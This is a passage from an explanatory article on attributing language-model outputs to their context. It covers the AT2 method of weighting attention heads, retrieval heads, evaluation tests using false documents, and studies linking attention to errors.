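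Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a report on an American football game to show how much heads differ. They asked Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, for the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. It answered 21 yards and added in a second sentence that he had made three, from 27, 21 and 25 yards. While the model generated the second sentence, head 4 of layer 19 gave large weights to "27", "21" and "25" in the report. Head 22 of layer 6 and head 10 of layer 25 attended to other parts of the text that seem unrelated. The attention weight averaged over all heads was highest on a seemingly arbitrary token.

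### AT2: one coefficient for each head

Someone could pick out the useful head here because the right numbers were easy to recognise. AT2, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, instead learns from ablations how far to rely on each head:

1. Take a document, a question and the model's answer. For each head h, add up its weights on the tokens of a source s (a sentence, for example) and average this sum over the tokens of the answer. The result is aₕ(s).
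2. Give the source the score Σₕ θₕ aₕ(s), where θₕ is the head's coefficient. At first, all the coefficients are equal, which amounts to plain averaging.
3. Remove each source with a probability of one half and record the probability of the original answer. Do this 32 times for each of 2,000 training examples.
4. Adjust the coefficients so that the total score of the remaining sources correlates as strongly as possible with the log-odds of the answer.
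5. For a new answer, keep the coefficients fixed and carry out only the first two steps.

To remove a source, the researchers mask its tokens so that no head can attend to them. They trained the coefficients using only single tokens as sources, but the same coefficients also worked well for whole sentences.

In the football example, the head with the largest coefficient attends to tokens that look very relevant, and the head with the coefficient closest to zero attends to unrelated ones. AT2's scores also resemble the scores ContextCite gives after 256 ablations.

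Clark and colleagues' classifier for BERT's attention weights learned its coefficients from annotated sentences. AT2 learns its coefficients from changes in the model's own output, so they reflect which heads' weights help predict what the output depends on. A large coefficient doesn't prove that a head causes this dependence, because a head could attend to the right sentence, add nothing useful to the model's computation, and still get a large coefficient.

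The training also doesn't fix the scale of the scores, because multiplying all the predictions for an answer by the same positive number doesn't change the correlation. A score of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that the probability would fall by 0.4. The scores can be used to compare sources for one answer, but the training doesn't make them comparable between answers.

### Accuracy and cost

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on 400 examples from each of six datasets. With Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, they traced answers and summaries back to the source documents (news articles, Wikipedia pages and search results). With DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out its reasoning before it responds, they traced the final response back to that reasoning and to the document, if there was one.

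AT2 did better than plain averaging and gradients on both the top-5 drop and the correlation score in each of these settings, and about as well as ContextCite's method with many ablations. Its advantage over averaging was especially clear for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging did badly. The large coefficients for Phi-3.5-mini are concentrated in the middle layers, but those for the other two models are spread over most layers, so a rule such as "use the middle layers" would not carry over to them.

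The coefficients transferred well between tasks. AT2 performed similarly whether the researchers trained it on examples of the task itself or on a general collection.

| Method | Extra work for each answer | Training beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Reading the weights | None |
| AT2 | Less than half a forward pass | About 64,000 forward passes |
| Gradients | At least one backward pass | None |
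| ContextCite's method | At least 32 forward passes | None |

The figure for AT2 includes recomputing the attention weights, since fast implementations of attention don't store them. After about 2,000 answers, AT2 has saved as much computation, compared with running 32 ablations per answer, as its training used.

These tests measure how well AT2 predicts the effects of removal, which is also what it was trained to predict. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried it on a practical task, answering HotpotQA questions. Each question requires facts from two passages, and most of the other passages in the prompt are distractions. The model answered once, AT2 scored the passages for that answer, and the model then answered again with only the highest-scoring ones. This improved the final answers more than selecting passages with plain averaging or with 32 ablations did. The researchers had trained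 AT2 on HotpotQA for this experiment.

The gain shows that the scores are useful but is weak evidence that they are faithful. If a distracting passage misled the model the first time, a faithful method would give that passage a high score and keep it. Better answers the second time suggest that AT2's scores also reflect which passages are relevant to the question.

### Heads that copy from the document

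Some of the heads that AT2 could draw on are known to copy tokens from the context. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identified them with a test that hides a short statement, the needle, in a long irrelevant text and asks the model for it. Under the rule as restated in *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), a head copies a token in the needle if it gives that token its largest weight while the model is generating the same token. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies, averaged over many tests. A head that copied 6 tokens of a 10-token needle would score 0.6 on that test.

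Models adapted for longer texts or conversation had the same retrieval heads as the original models, so one set of coefficients could plausibly work for many kinds of question.

A retrieval head's attention weight identifies the source of a copied word fairly directly. But the definition of a retrieval head doesn't cover paraphrases or answers that combine several facts. In the football example, a retrieval head could show where the model found "21", but not how the model selected 21 as the shortest of the three distances.

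### Tests in which the source is known

Removing a passage to measure its influence has the same drawback as other ablations, since the shortened document may be unlike anything in the training data. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving models false information that contradicts what they learned in training. For example, a model may have learned that the football club Newport County is based in Newport, while the document places the club in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the document.

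They compared four methods on five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Two of the methods show the attention weights of a single head. One uses the last-layer head that contributes most to the answer. The other, MechLight, searches all layers for the head that most favours the answer over its rival, here "Ankara" over "Newport". The table shows how highly each method ranked the answer word in the document. A method would score 1 if it always ranked that word first and 0.5 if it always ranked it second.

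| Method | One false document | Two false documents |
|---|---|---|
| MechLight | 0.345 | 0.526 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.310 | 0.436 |
| Blanking one token at a time | 0.175 | not stated |
| One head from the last layer | 0.147 | 0.162 |

The last column and the figure of 0.147 are averages over models and datasets, while the other figures are medians. Attention weights gave both the best and the worst results, depending on the choice of head. This fits the reasoning behind AT2, although MechLight differs from the other attention method in two ways, either of which could explain its advantage. MechLight also requires the rival answer in advance, which a user usually wouldn't have.

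All four methods worked poorly on long documents. When a model read two long documents that named different cities, the two attention methods tended to favour the earlier document and the other two tended to favour the later one, even after the researchers swapped the documents. A method can therefore highlight a passage partly because of its position.

The single last-layer head was also nearly useless for telling whether an answer came from the document or from memory. Using attention from more layers can help. In *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026), a measure of how much weight each layer put on the context detected reliance on memory with a score of 0.846 in Mistral and 0.784 in Llama, where 0.5 is chance. The size of each layer's gradients scored exactly 0.5.

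### How the choice of test changes the ranking

Tests that remove words can be unfair in less obvious ways. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* warns that the top-k drop and the correlation score tend to favour methods that work by removal. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* found a worse problem in a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. On film reviews, random scores did better than the last layer's attention weights (0.132 against 0.052) because they kept about 80 words of a review, compared with 17 for the attention weights.

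The paper corrected this by making every method keep the same expected share of the words. The table shows its average scores for Llama-3.1-8B over five datasets, with higher scores being better. Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method, combines gradients with a smoothed form of attention. The last column leaves out BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

| Method | Keeping high-scoring words | Removing them | Removing them, without BoolQ |
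|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer's attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.567 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.542 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.568 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.550 |
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.502 |

In the removal test, attention does slightly worse than random scores on average, but BoolQ dominates that average because its values are several times higher than those for most of the other datasets. Without BoolQ, attention does better than random scores, integrated gradients and Grad-ELLM, though the differences are small. No method has a clear lead with Mistral-7B either. These results don't support ranking attention above or below gradients in general.

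The ranking can also change when the goal is to find support for an answer. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) adapted AT2 to models that choose from a fixed set of answers without writing text. The researchers trained one set of coefficients on the effects of removing single sentences or similar units, using the attention weights from the end of the prompt. On 3,279 questions from seven datasets, they then checked whether the highest-scoring units were the ones human annotators had marked as evidence for the correct answer.

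On Google's Gemma models, Jevidence found the marked evidence more often than AT2, ContextCite with 128 ablations, or removing one unit at a time. It was 68 to 88 times faster than ContextCite. Most of its advantage over AT2 came from also using the weights of the positions just before the last one.

Jevidence surprisingly did better than single removals, even though it learned only from them. The gap was largest where removal is uninformative, such as when the document repeats the evidence or the model answers without relying on the document. Jevidence could also find the evidence for the correct answer when the model had answered wrongly, which helps someone who wants to check a fact. But a passage that supports the correct answer can't fully explain why the model gave a different one.

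### More attention to a false claim

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) reported a link between attention and errors. They gave ten language models prompts such as "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, even if X is false, but the models often answered no because they checked whether X was true. Adding to the prompt that the models' job was not fact-checking raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over four ways of stating a belief.

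Nguyen and Salim measured the share of the last prompt token's attention that went to each false claim, averaged over all heads and layers. This share was higher on average when the model answered wrongly. The difference was significant in nine of the ten models and close to zero in the other, Llama 3.2 3B.

Longer claims contain more tokens and so tend to receive more weight. If models also made more mistakes on longer claims, length alone could produce the link. Nguyen and Salim therefore fitted the formula

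share = a + b × wrong + c × number of tokens in the claim

where "wrong" is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The coefficient b estimates the difference between wrong and right answers for claims of the same length. It was positive in every model and again significant in nine. In Qwen 3.5 27B, for example, the raw difference was 2.2 percentage points and b was 1.5, so length accounted for about a third of the difference.

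Controlling for length doesn't rule out other causes. An obviously false claim might both attract more attention and be more likely to provoke a correction, without the attention causing the correction. The share is averaged over all heads, so it could also rise just because attention sinks received less weight. A high share also isn't evidence that a claim is false, since every claim in this comparison was false.

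To test for a causal effect, Nguyen and Salim lowered the attention scores between the answer and the claim by an amount they chose separately for each model. This is the reverse of Dangal and Shakya's experiment with function words. The table gives the share of attention for false claims and the accuracy for true and false claims combined.

| Model | Share when right | Share when wrong | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
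|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 3.8% | 7.1% | 64.7% | 64.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 5.4% | 7.1% | 63.2% | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 2.2% | 73.9% | 82.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 40.1% | 37.7% |

Only Llama 3.1 8B improved clearly. Its accuracy at judging whether the claims were true fell by just one point, so the change hadn't simply made it more likely to answer yes. Attention to the claim seems to cause some of this model's errors. Yet Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, the model with the largest relative difference in attention, didn't improve, which shows that the size of a correlation is a poor guide to an intervention's effect. This doesn't prove that attention to the claim was harmless in Qwen, because the other prompt tokens could still attend to the claim and pass its content on.

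### What a learned score predicts

AT2 has stronger support than this correlation because its developers tested its predictions by removing sentences from new examples. AT2 predicts that removing a high-scoring sentence would lower the probability of the answer more than removing a low-scoring one.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues give two reasons why the prediction can fail. First, AT2's scores are additive, like ContextCite's, so they can't represent sentences that matter only in combination. Second, the attention weights relate to every word the model might write next. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, even though it can write only one.

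Even an accurate prediction doesn't describe the model's reasoning. High scores for "27", "21" and "25" suggest that the answer depended on those numbers, but they don't show whether the model compared the three distances or arrived at 21 in some other way. The same applies when researchers trace a response back to the reasoning the model wrote before it. A high score for one step means that the response depended on that text, but the text may still misdescribe how the model reached its conclusion.

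AT2 also ranks some sentence first when the model answered entirely from memory. Because the scores have no fixed scale, they don't reliably show when this has happened. A user with access to the model can check by removing the top sentence and recomputing the probability of the answer, which takes a single forward pass. A large drop confirms that the answer depended on the sentence, but a small one could also mean that the document gives the same information elsewhere.
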